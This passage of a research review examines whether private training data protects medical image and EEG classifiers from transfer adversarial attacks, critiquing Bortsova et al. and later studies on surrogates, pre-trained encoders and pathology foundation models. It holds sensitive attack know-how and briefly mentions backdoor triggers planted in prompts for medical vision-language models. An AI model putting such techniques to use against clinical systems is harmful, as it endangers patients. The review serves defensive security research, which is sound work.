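Private medical datasets are often small, so Bortsova and colleagues also trained targets on the tenth of d1 and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of d2. The attacks had almost no effect when the networks started from random weights. When the target and surrogate had the same design, the target's AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60 for the retina, from 0.64 to 0.63 for the chest and from 0.81 to 0.78 for tissue.

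The researchers conclude that separate data protects even more when the target's dataset is small. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't include a surrogate trained on the same tenth of d1 as the target. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the attacks failed because the attacker lacked the target's data, or because attacks transfer poorly to networks trained on few images, even if the attacker has the same images.

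The retinal result is also uninformative because the model's clean AUC is only 0.61. The model has learned very little about the disease, so it may not rely on the patterns that the surrogate exploits, and no hospital would want to use it. The chest model, at 0.64, is not much better.

The tissue result deserves more weight because the target trained on 14,892 patches was a reasonably good classifier. It lost only 0.03 to the attack, while the target trained on the full d1 lost about 0.20. The toy example doesn't predict this difference, because in it the harm an outsider can do depends on the size of the outsider's dataset, not the target's. Perhaps a network trained on few examples learns somewhat different patterns rather than a noisier version of the same ones. The small target's resistance would be good news for developers with small archives if it held for networks that start from pre-trained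 weights, but it did not hold in the retinal task. When target and surrogate shared a design and both started from ImageNet weights, the small target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

### How well do two halves of a public dataset represent private data?

Both halves of each public dataset came from the same population, whereas a real private archive would often differ from anything an outsider could collect. The surrogate also shared the target's image preparation, data augmentation (the flips, rotations and other variations that enlarge a training set), loss function and training procedure, all of which a real outsider would have to guess. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that sharing these settings may make models more alike, and they encourage other researchers to test them. In these respects, the experiment probably understates how much protection a real private archive gives.

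In other respects the experiment may overstate the protection, mainly because the attacks were simple. Neither FGSM nor PGD is designed specifically to transfer between models. PGD uses its twenty steps to fit the alteration to one surrogate, and in the retinal task it did less harm to the target than FGSM's single step. Newer methods are designed to avoid this overfitting, for example by smoothing the gradient across steps, computing it on resized copies of the image, or combining several surrogates.

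Bortsova and colleagues had an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121 trained on d2, but they report only attacks that use one surrogate at a time. Combining surrogates could well narrow the gap between shared and separate data, because it reduces the noise in the attacker's gradient. It wouldn't remove all the noise, because networks trained on the same d2 images share the quirks of those images.

Later work on medical images gives only weak evidence about the size of this effect. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks on seven networks, using tissue, skin, retinal and chest images. Attacks based on a single surrogate succeeded against other networks about 81% of the time, while an attack that combined surrogates succeeded 92.3% of the time. However, the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, not on the medical tasks, so they were not working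 medical classifiers. The combined attack also appears to have used gradients from every network in a family, which would include the target itself. That might explain why it did almost as well against "unseen" networks as it did when it had the target's weights (93.4%).

*S⁴ST* (2024) is more relevant to a working system. It tests an attack based on rescaling the image against classifiers of NIH chest X-rays. The surrogate was a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on ImageNet, and the targets included networks with other designs and networks pre-trained on chest X-rays. The attack substantially reduced the targets' AUC and outperformed the methods it was compared with. It could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, about three times the limit used by Bortsova and colleagues. The test varied design and pre-training, but did not compare surrogates trained on the same patients as the target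 with surrogates trained on different patients. It therefore shows that stronger transfer attacks on chest X-rays exist, but not how much private data would weaken them.

Another gap is that Bortsova and colleagues compared shared and separate data at only one alteration size, ε = 0.02. With shared data, doubling ε to 0.04 lowered the average attacked AUC in the tissue task from 0.56 to about 0.40. Larger alterations would presumably also do more harm to systems with private data and, if the geometric account is right, might cancel much of the benefit of separate data.

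It is hard to say whether the factors favouring the attacker outweigh those favouring the defender. Under fairly simple attacks, the experiment supports the direction of the claim much better than it supports any particular number.

### Replications since 2021

No other study appears to have compared shared and separate training patients on medical images while holding everything else constant. Part of the reason may be that few researchers study attackers who can't query the target. Dong and colleagues list nearly sixty studies of attacks on medical image analysis up to 2024, and fewer than a third include such an attacker.

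Some later work also kept the assumption that Bortsova and colleagues had criticised. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (2022), the surrogate and the target were trained on the same collection of chest X-rays. Transfer attacks reduced the target's accuracy from 87% to 64% with FGSM and 67% with PGD, while white-box attacks reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 91% to 8%. Transfer can therefore be fairly weak even when the data are shared, but without a second dataset the study could not measure the effect of keeping training data private.

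*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) addresses a related assumption, that attackers will struggle because they can't get medical training images. It covers universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier when added to many different images. When classifiers had first been trained on natural images, attackers could compute these patterns from everyday photographs instead of medical images. This comparison varied the images used to compute the pattern, not the images used to train a surrogate, so it is not a replication. It suggests that withholding medical images hinders attackers less than one might expect.

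Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing attacks across hospitals in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*. They used each of six DenseNet-121 models to attack the others. The models were trained on different chest X-ray collections, including the NIH collection, CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC. All the test images came from the NIH collection, and the attack, PGD, could change each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255. The table gives the percentage of altered images for which the target model's top-ranked label was correct.

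| Target's training data | Attack using the target's own weights | Attacks prepared on the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 15.7–15.8 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 9.0–10.0 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 8.0–8.5 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 7.1–7.3 |
| Combined collections | 4.8 | 2.3–2.5 |

At face value, these results mean that private training data gave almost no protection, because attacks using a surrogate trained on another collection did about as much harm as attacks using the target's own weights.

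There are good reasons to be cautious about these results, though. For three of the six targets, every attack from another model did more harm than the white-box attack, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Ghamizi and colleagues report clean AUCs above 0.79, but not how often the top-ranked label was correct before the attack. If that figure was already low, the attacks may have changed little, and the results would look much the same whichever surrogate the attacker used. Accuracy on this measure also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as they increased the attack budget. They call this unexpected and suggest that 25 steps were too few for the larger budgets.

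The study therefore neither refutes nor supports the finding of Bortsova and colleagues. Most of its models come from a public software library, so repeating the test with AUC, and with clean results for comparison, should not take much work. A repeat test would show whether training on another hospital's images weakens an attack more than training on other patients from the same collection.

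## Partial overlap, other sources and other labels

Bortsova and colleagues compared an attacker who had all of the target's development images with attackers who had none of them. Many developers combine their own scans with a public collection, so an attacker can get some of the images but not all. The attacker's images may also come from other scanners and other patients, and the attacker may not know which diagnoses the target distinguishes. Researchers have studied each of these differences, though mostly on everyday photographs.

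### Mixing public and private data

Suppose a developer trains on N images, and a fraction f of them come from a public collection that the attacker also has. The earlier toy example can cover this case if each training image contributes its own share of the noise. A surrogate trained on the public images alone then picks up some of the same noise as the target, and the cosine between their gradients is

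cos θ ≈ √((|u|² + v/N) / (|u|² + v/(fN)))

The table keeps the earlier values (|u|² = 1 and v/N = 1) and shows how much a change of length 1 raises the target's loss.

| Attacker's images | Rise, if the target also trained on them | Rise, if the target did not |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| N/2 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| N/4 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| N/10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With these values, images from the target's own training set are worth twice as much to the attacker as the same number of other images. An attacker who has only the public quarter of a mixed dataset (0.89) does more harm than one who has collected N images the target never saw (0.71). A developer whose data are three-quarters private may therefore get much less protection than one whose data are all private. The factor of two comes from the chosen noise level and shrinks towards one as the target's dataset grows.

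Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, measured the effect of partial overlap directly. They kept every training set the same size and varied the share of images that the target and surrogate had in common from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25%. They also varied how many classes the two models shared. For each combination, they trained both models from scratch five times with the same network design and recorded how far the attack lowered the target's accuracy.

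They did this on four collections. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Mini-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives the correlation between the attack's success and each kind of overlap.

| Collection | Classes | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
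| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two collections with 100 classes, attacks clearly worked better when the models had more images in common. The share of common images accounts for about two thirds of the variation in success between combinations. The correlation was weak on Fashion-MNIST (0.32) and negative on CIFAR-10 (−0.43), where attacks tended to work less well when the models had more images in common. The CIFAR-100 experiment had 25 combinations. If the others had about as many, the Fashion-MNIST correlation could easily be due to chance, and the CIFAR-10 correlation is borderline.

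Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between collections. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100. In the toy example, sharing images matters most when each model has learned from few images. That would explain a weak correlation on the ten-class collections but not a negative one. If this explanation is right, partial overlap should matter more for a rare disease with a few hundred examples than for a common one with tens of thousands.

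A correlation also measures only how consistently success rises with overlap, not how much protection separate data gives. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, which is 30% of the range if values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Bortsova and colleagues allowed only 1%. Such large changes probably hide some of the benefit of separate data, so these results shouldn't be used to estimate that benefit for a medical system.

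A small overlap may be enough for a damaging attack. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train one model together without pooling their data. They divided CIFAR-10 equally among 100 participants and assumed that a few of them later used their own images to train a surrogate. When the surrogate was trained on images from five participants, 70% of attacks transferred, and with seven participants, 80% did. The rate was 72% for a surrogate trained on all the images, but they had stopped its training early.

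These attackers are insiders, so the claim about private data doesn't cover them, but their position resembles that of an outsider facing a developer whose data are 5% public. The experiment can't show whether the overlap helped, because Li and colleagues didn't report a surrogate trained on an equal number of images not used to train the target. Any 2,500 CIFAR-10 images may be enough to prepare a good attack. They did find that transfer fell when participants' data differed more.

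### Partial knowledge in the FAIL model

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) uses the FAIL model to describe an attacker by the features they can see, the algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage to change parts of the input. For example, a dermatologist attacking a commercial classifier might know its network design from a publication, have the tenth of its training images that is public, and be free to alter the whole photograph. Describing the attack in this detail gives a far better picture of the risk than calling it "black-box".

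Suciu and colleagues applied the model to an attack on classifiers of handwritten digits. The attack was meant to make a classifier output a specific wrong digit, and such attacks are usually harder to transfer than those where any error counts as success. Each row of the table comes from 100 attempts.

| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% | 80% |
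| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| The design (surrogate had one layer fewer) | 99% | 10% |
| The design (surrogate had narrower layers) | 82% | 20% |
| A 3-pixel border of every image | 67% | 3% |
| A 6-pixel border of every image | 86% | 7% |

The attack succeeded 80% of the time when it used the target's own weights and 18% of the time when it used a surrogate trained without 30% of the target's images. The experiment doesn't show that hiding those images caused the drop, because it didn't test a separately trained surrogate with the target's design and all of its images. Much of the drop may come from moving the attack between any two separately trained networks, since attackers who had all the images but a somewhat different network succeeded no more than 20% of the time. Having more images didn't help much, as an attacker with 80% of the training set and additional images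 from the same source succeeded 18–19% of the time.

The gap between the two columns is more informative. An attacker who tested the attack on the surrogate would have expected it to work nine times in ten, but it worked on the target fewer than two times in ten. Someone who can't query the target has no easy way to find this out before submitting a real claim.

The border results suggest that not knowing how a developer crops or prepares images could hinder an outsider more than not having the training data. However, the test images were digits only 28 pixels wide, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on medical scans.

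### Different diagnostic categories

An outsider may also train a surrogate on different labels from the ones the target model uses. Richards and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to obtain drugs by fooling a hospital's system that assesses pain from facial expressions. The patient could collect pictures of faces, but wouldn't know which of medicine's many ways of classifying pain the hospital's model uses.

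The same problem arises with chest X-rays. The NIH collection and CheXpert each define fourteen categories, but only seven findings appear in both. A surrogate trained on the NIH images produces no score for fractures, which only CheXpert lists. In a yes-or-no task such as detecting diabetic eye disease, the attacker can guess the categories, though perhaps not how severe the disease must be to count as a yes.

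Sharing fewer classes made attacks weaker in three of the four collections that Richards and colleagues tested, and slightly stronger in the fourth, CIFAR-100. The effect on reliability was more consistent. On both 100-class collections, success varied more between training runs when the models shared fewer classes. An attacker who has only one chance, because a failed attempt may alert the defender, would have to plan for an unlucky result. The variation also matters to the developer, because some surrogates may work well even when the average success rate is low.

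Unfamiliar categories may hinder attackers less than these results suggest. Richards and colleagues also tested a modified attack that depends less on any one class. Its success hardly varied with the number of shared classes but rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. They suggest that a developer can estimate the least an attacker could achieve by running this attack with few shared classes and no shared images.

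When the researchers trained both the surrogate and the target on adversarial examples, a standard defence known as adversarial training, the targets were less accurate under attack than ordinary ones, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap grew as the two models had fewer classes in common. This doesn't show that adversarial training makes a medical system easier to attack, because the training usually lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean images, and using it on the surrogate too may have made the surrogate's attacks transfer better.

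### Images from another source

Two collections can use the same categories but take their images from different sources. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for such differences. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and class balance (the proportion of examples in each class). The target and surrogate can match or differ on each, which gives eight cases. An attacker who can't see inside the target usually won't know which case applies.

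They tested the framework on three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected 10,000 images from Bing and 10,000 from Google, then trained 24 networks using three designs and four class balances. Seven of their attacks used a surrogate's gradients or scores.

Network design had the clearest effect. The attacks did much better in the four cases where target and surrogate shared a design, including the two where their images came from different search engines. The strongest attack, designed to transfer, succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases on the men-and-women task, presumably the same four. This suggests that a different source of images gives little protection when the designs match. But the attacks could degrade the images considerably, and when success is already close to 100%, any effect of the source is hard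 to see.

Alecci and colleagues examined the source of the images by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. Because the source differed in both groups, the comparison can show that one direction is easier, but not that a difference in source weakens an attack. On the men-and-women task, attacks on Google-trained targets were more successful, perhaps because those targets were less accurate even before the attacks. Confusingly, the researchers write that the two distributions almost coincide for cats and dogs, yet that is the task for which they report a significant difference (p = 0.01).

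The published raw results may allow a more useful comparison. In one of the eight cases, the target and surrogate share a source and a design but not a class balance, and in another they share only the design. Comparing these two cases would show how much a change of source matters, although it couldn't separate the effect of different individual images from that of a different population.

Their results on class balance may matter for medicine because disease is usually the rarer class. When only 20% of the target's training images belonged to one class, attacks could easily make the target mistake images of that class for the common one, but the reverse was very hard. In a screening system trained mostly on healthy patients, this would make it easier to hide disease than to fake it. That would help an insurer trying to avoid paying for surgery more than a doctor billing for unnecessary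 treatment. However, developers often rebalance their data during training, and Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) point out in *DUMB and DUMBer* that this creates another difference between the attacker's training data and the target's.

The phrase "cross-dataset" can easily mislead, as a study of deepfake detectors shows. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the framework to five detectors and two collections of real and faked faces, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the detectors misclassified. FPBA is an attack designed for deepfake detectors.

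| Images attacked | Attack prepared on | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | the target itself | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| FaceForensics++ | another detector | 89.8 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| Celeb-DF | the target itself | 65.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Celeb-DF | another detector | 66.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |

In the Celeb-DF experiment, Serrano and colleagues trained every detector, both target and surrogate, on FaceForensics++. Only the images under attack came from Celeb-DF. The attacker therefore had all of the defender's training data, so the results can't show whether keeping that data private would help. They don't support the paper's conclusion that attackers don't need data like the defender's.

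The figures are hard to interpret even as a measure of attacks on unfamiliar images. The detectors were much worse on unaltered Celeb-DF images, with an AUC of 79.8% against 95.4%, and the success rates seem to include images they would have misclassified without an attack. That may be why attacks prepared on another detector appear to do slightly better than attacks prepared on the target itself. The deepfake study by Mamede, Neto and Sequeira is better evidence about the effect of different training data, because its detectors were trained on different data.

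### From one hospital to another

None of these experiments used medical images, and the study a developer would most want seems not to exist. It would attack a target model trained on one hospital's scans, and compare surrogates trained on another hospital's scans with surrogates trained on other patients from the target's own hospital. The training sets would have equal numbers of images and the same categories. The chest X-ray experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues came closest, but it lacked the clean results needed to interpret it.

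Recent medical work has focused on other questions. Curl and colleagues included CheXpert among their test images and noted its "distribution shifts", but they varied the network design rather than the hospital that supplied the training data. As late as August 2026, *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* described research on attacks in this area as "comparatively limited".

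*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) argues that hospitals in a federated network standardise their images, which makes their data more alike and attacks more transferable. An outsider's attacks would also transfer more easily if the outsider followed the same published standard. This is a drawback of standardisation, which otherwise helps a model work at more than one hospital.

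Two hospitals' developers would probably also train their models differently. In *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024) trained several networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, each with its own design and training settings, and combined their answers. This raised accuracy against one of the strongest transfer attacks by up to about 40%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1.1% and 13.5%. The gain comes from combining varied networks, so we can't tell how much the separate data contributed. The result does support the suggestion by Bortsova and colleagues that experiments overstate an outside attacker's strength when the surrogate copies the target's training settings.

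## Public pre-trained models as a way round private data

In the experiments where private data helped most, every network started from random weights. Few medical developers work that way, since starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet has long been standard practice, as Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues noted in *Transfusion* (2019). Many newer systems start from a public encoder, a network that turns an image or recording into a list of numbers called features. The developer's own classifier then uses these features to reach a diagnosis. In both cases, an outsider can download the same starting network, even if the developer keeps the medical data private.

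### Why a shared start keeps models similar

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained copies of ResNet-50, a common network design, on CheXpert chest X-rays, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They then compared the features that pairs of trained networks computed, using a score that is 1 for equivalent features and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

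| Part of the network | Both started from ImageNet | Both started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Block 1 | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Block 2 | 0.61 | 0.0004 |
| Block 3 | 0.41 | 0.0004 |
| Block 4 (last) | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The pre-trained networks were most alike in their early layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Raghu and colleagues found that large networks also changed least in their earliest layers during medical training. Every altered image passes through those layers first, which may be why it helps an attacker so much to start from the same pre-trained network as the target.

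Neyshabur and colleagues blended the weights of two trained networks and tested the result. When both networks had started from pre-trained weights, the blend worked about as well as the originals. It did much worse when they had started from random weights, even the same ones. The similarity between pre-trained networks therefore seems to come from what they learned during pre-training, not just from sharing a starting point.

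Both networks in each pair were trained on the same X-rays, so the experiment can't show how similar they would be if trained on different private data. They would probably be somewhat less alike. The weights of two fine-tuned networks were 200 apart and 237 from the ImageNet starting weights, so fine-tuning must have moved both networks partly in the same direction, which might not happen with separate datasets.

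The toy example can include a shared start. Suppose each model's gradient also contains a part s inherited from the starting network, at right angles to the common part u. If both sides have N images, the cosine becomes

cos θ ≈ (|u|² + |s|²) / (|u|² + |s|² + v/N)

With the earlier values (|u|² = 1 and v/N = 1), separate data halves the effect of the attack when the models inherit nothing. It reduces the effect by a third if |s|² = 1, and by only a fifth if |s|² = 3. By this calculation, private data still helps, but it helps less as the models keep more of what they inherited.

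### Pre-training with shared medical data

Bortsova and colleagues trained each network design on the same half of the development data, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights, and tested every combination of target and surrogate. The table gives the target's AUC. In the rows for attacks, the first figure is for a surrogate with the same design as the target, and the second is for one with the other design.

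| Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | (no attack) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | (no attack) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |

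When the attacker's and target's retinal models both started from ImageNet weights, the attack made the target score almost every diseased eye below almost every healthy one. Finlayson and colleagues got nearly the same result in 2018 (an AUC of 0.002), also with shared pre-training. The ImageNet weights may have contributed as much to their results as the shared medical data did.

In the retinal results, attacks worked better when the surrogate had the same kind of start as the target. Against a target that started from random weights, the pre-trained surrogate did less harm (0.63) than one that had also started from random weights (0.44). The advantage of pre-trained surrogates therefore can't come mainly from their being better classifiers.

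An attacker doesn't need to start from the same pre-trained weights as the target. Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 have different layers and can't share weights. Attacks between retinal models of these two designs still reduced the target's AUC to 0.24 when the models were pre-trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.55 when they weren't. Bortsova and colleagues infer that networks of either design keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet.

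For lymph-node tissue, pre-training had the opposite effect. With the same design, the attacked AUC was 0.61 when both models started from ImageNet and 0.41 when neither did. The researchers point out that pre-training raised clean AUC most for the retina (by 0.08), less for the chest (0.03) and not at all for tissue, and that its effect on transfer followed the same order. They attribute this to a network keeping more of its pre-training when it is useful. This is plausible, though three tasks are very few to establish a trend.

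Pre-training can therefore help or hurt a developer. If an attacker happened to use the most damaging kind of surrogate in the table, the developer of a tissue model would be better off with ImageNet weights (0.61) than with random ones (0.41). The developer of a retinal model would be much worse off with ImageNet weights (0.00, against 0.44 with random ones).

### Private medical data with a public start

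In all of those tests, the surrogate had the target's medical images. The next table gives the results for the small targets, trained on a tenth of d1, when the surrogates' medical images came only from other patients. Both the targets and the surrogates were pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Task | Target's images | Clean AUC | Attacked, same design | Attacked, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
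| Retina | 3,906 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Chest | 3,989 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Tissue | 14,892 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The retinal result is the most serious evidence against relying on private data alone. The surrogate had never seen any of the target's images, yet its attack made the target rank most healthy eyes above diseased ones. Another surrogate, which had all of a pre-trained target's images but started from random weights, only reduced that target's AUC to 0.80. The comparison is rough, because the second target had ten times as much data and its surrogate was a weaker classifier. Even so, starting from the right pre-trained weights apparently helped the attacker far more than having the target's images.

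A developer with private retinal images can therefore end up with a more vulnerable system than a developer with public ones. The private system above fell to an AUC of 0.13, but a system trained from random weights on public images fell only to 0.44, even though the attack used a surrogate that had the same images and design and also started from random weights. In the other two tasks, however, the small private systems kept a higher AUC under attack than the public ones.

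The study doesn't show how much private data protects a pre-trained system because, as with the small targets that started from random weights, no two tests differ only in their training data. Most developers use pre-training, so this comparison is probably the most important experiment that Bortsova and colleagues left out.

### Everyday photographs in place of medical images

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* shows that universal patterns made without medical images can fool medical classifiers. The researchers computed one pattern for each classifier from 100,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on skin photographs, chest X-rays and cross-sectional scans of the retina. The patterns may have worked because a fine-tuned network still responds to everyday photographs much as it did before fine-tuning.

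A pattern about 4% as strong as an average image changed the networks' answers for roughly 80% of skin images and 50% of chest X-rays. Patterns twice as strong changed 40–60% of answers for retinal scans. Photographs from another public collection, which the networks had never trained on, worked about as well as ImageNet.

The chest result stopped at 50% because the algorithm mostly learned to push images towards "normal", and half the test X-rays were normal already. It learned this because the classifier labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia. An attacker with only photographs could therefore make this system miss pneumonia more easily than falsely report it. When the attack targeted "normal", the pattern made the same network classify 97.6% of X-rays as normal. When it targeted pneumonia, the network classified only 60.0% as pneumonia, compared with 45.0% with random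 noise.

However, the researchers computed each pattern from the target's own gradients, so these are white-box attacks and don't contradict the claim about private data. The experiment shows that an attacker who has the weights doesn't need the medical images, but not that this is true for an attacker without the weights. The researchers argue that an attacker might estimate the weights, because so many systems are built on a few public networks, but they didn't test this.

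### Attacks from a public encoder on private EEG models

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tests an attack on models for EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. The attacker can download the public pre-trained encoder but can't see or query the private model built on it.

The attacker also needs a few labelled recordings for the same task, 20 per class in the main experiments. The attacker passes these through the encoder and averages the features of each class to get a typical point for that class. The distance of a new recording from these points then serves as a crude classifier, and the attacker can use its gradient to work out how to alter the recording. Each signal value could change by at most a tenth of its channel's standard deviation.

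Cong and colleagues tested three encoders on three tasks: detecting seizures, recognising emotions and identifying which movement a person was imagining. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so guessing between two classes scores 50%. Across 36 configurations, the attack reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points, from 60.4% to 37.5%. An earlier attack that ignored the classes reduced it by 5.9 points.

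The average fall was 31.8 points when the private model's developer had kept the encoder frozen and trained only a simple classifier on top, but 14.0 points when the developer had fine-tuned the whole network.

Seizure detection is the most clearly medical of the three tasks. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after the attack, as percentages. "New" means the model had not trained on the patient, and "same" means it had trained on other recordings from that patient.

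| Patients | Encoder | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | LaBraM | 55.6 → 31.2 | 59.0 → 48.7 |
| New | Neuro-GPT | 65.4 → 7.2 | 68.5 → 62.9 |
| New | CBraMod | 54.0 → 33.8 | 58.8 → 53.2 |
| Same | LaBraM | 70.1 → 50.5 | 64.0 → 60.6 |
| Same | Neuro-GPT | 70.5 → 39.8 | 85.5 → 63.4 |
| Same | CBraMod | 70.5 → 54.9 | 81.8 → 77.4 |

The fully fine-tuned seizure detectors lost 8.6 points on average, much less than the headline figure. Several were little better than guessing before the attack, particularly on new patients. The two best detectors, which a clinic might consider, lost 22.1 and 4.4 points. A developer couldn't have known in advance which of their encoders would be safer.

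The main experiments also gave the attacker unusually good recordings. Cong and colleagues took the attacker's labelled examples from the same pool as the victim's training data, though they kept the two sets separate. In the "same patient" tests, this pool included the people whose recordings the attack later altered. The average fall across all three tasks was about 28 points in those tests and 18 on new patients. The second figure is closer to what an outsider could achieve.

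Another test used examples from a different dataset, recorded with different equipment and a different protocol. All the examples, 74 per class, came from one person. The average fall across six imagined-movement models was 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 for the same models when the attack used 20 examples per class from the victim's own pool. The gap would probably be wider with equal numbers, since 100 examples per class from the pool produced a fall of 30.3 points. Private data unlike the attacker's therefore gave some protection, but one volunteer's recordings were enough for a damaging attack.

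Full fine-tuning gave no such protection with a fourth encoder, MIRepNet, which its developers had pre-trained specifically for imagined movement. Its fully fine-tuned models fell from 58.3% to 9.7% on new people and from 70.5% to 10.6% on the same people, about as badly as the frozen versions. This fits the retinal results, where the most useful pre-training also gave attackers the most to exploit. The result is worrying because medical developers increasingly choose encoders made for their own specialty.

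Cong and colleagues didn't attack models built on a different encoder from the attacker's, so some of the harm might come from features that any good EEG model learns rather than from the shared public encoder.

### Medical foundation models as a shared weak point

Several organisations have released pathology foundation models, which are large encoders pre-trained on many tissue images for use in a range of tasks. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a single noise pattern on one of these models, UNI2-h, and added it to images for seven models. The pattern is designed to make the encoder's features for an altered image as different as possible from those for the original, so the attacker does not need to know which diagnosis the features will be used for.

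The task was to sort patches of bowel tissue into nine types. The pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h itself to 12.3%, about the level of guessing. It also reduced accuracy with Virchow2 from 97.2% to 25.5%, and with Prov-GigaPath from 96.4% to 48.7%, although it was computed without either model's weights. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Computing the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

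These encoders come from different developers, so a system may inherit a weakness even if the attacker guesses the wrong encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have all learned to represent tissue in similar ways. If so, the field's shared features would be a weak point, in addition to any particular encoder file.

The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. The pattern could change each pixel by up to 20 grey levels out of 255, about eight times the limit that Bortsova and colleagues used. All the encoders stayed frozen, and the simple classifiers on top of them were trained on the same public collection that supplied the 900 images. When the researchers applied the pattern to another collection, of six cancer types, accuracy fell by only about 20%. They conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are open to such attacks, but they tested none. A system that had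 fine-tuned its encoder on private slides might well lose less accuracy, as most of the EEG models did.

For models that combine images and text, the evidence is thinner. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes transferable attacks on medical vision-language models and attributes their success to features that the models share. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies hidden triggers planted in the prompts that developers share for such models. Triggers made for one public chest X-ray model, MedCLIP, worked almost as well on another, BioMedCLIP, but triggers made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Planting a trigger is a different attack from altering an image, so this result shows only that public medical models can have weaknesses in common.

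Developers of clinical language models also take a general model and train it further on private health records, as *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Outside medicine, *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that text that fools a released model also tends to fool a fine-tuned copy. Nobody appears to have tested whether this holds for a language model fine-tuned on patient records.

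### Reducing the inherited weakness

Fine-tuning the whole encoder is the easiest improvement, and it usually doesn't reduce accuracy. In the 36 EEG configurations, fully fine-tuned models averaged 63.5% balanced accuracy on clean recordings, compared with 57.3% for models with a frozen encoder. Under attack, the fully fine-tuned models averaged 49.5% and the frozen-encoder models 25.5%. Full fine-tuning takes more computation, and the MIRepNet results show that it can fail.

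A model trained from random weights inherits nothing from a public model, but how much this lowers AUC varies a great deal. In the retinal task of Bortsova and colleagues, clean AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.86 with 39,030 images, and from 0.88 to 0.61 with 3,906. Few clinics would accept the second loss. Raghu and colleagues found a much smaller loss on a different retinal collection. With the full collection, a ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.967 with pre-training and 0.964 without, and with only 5,000 images it reached 0.946 and 0.922. A network about a third of the size reached 0.936 from random weights on the same 5,000 images, only 0.01 below the pre-trained ResNet-50. Differences in the images, labels and training methods could all explain the disagreement, so a developer would have to measure the loss on their own data.

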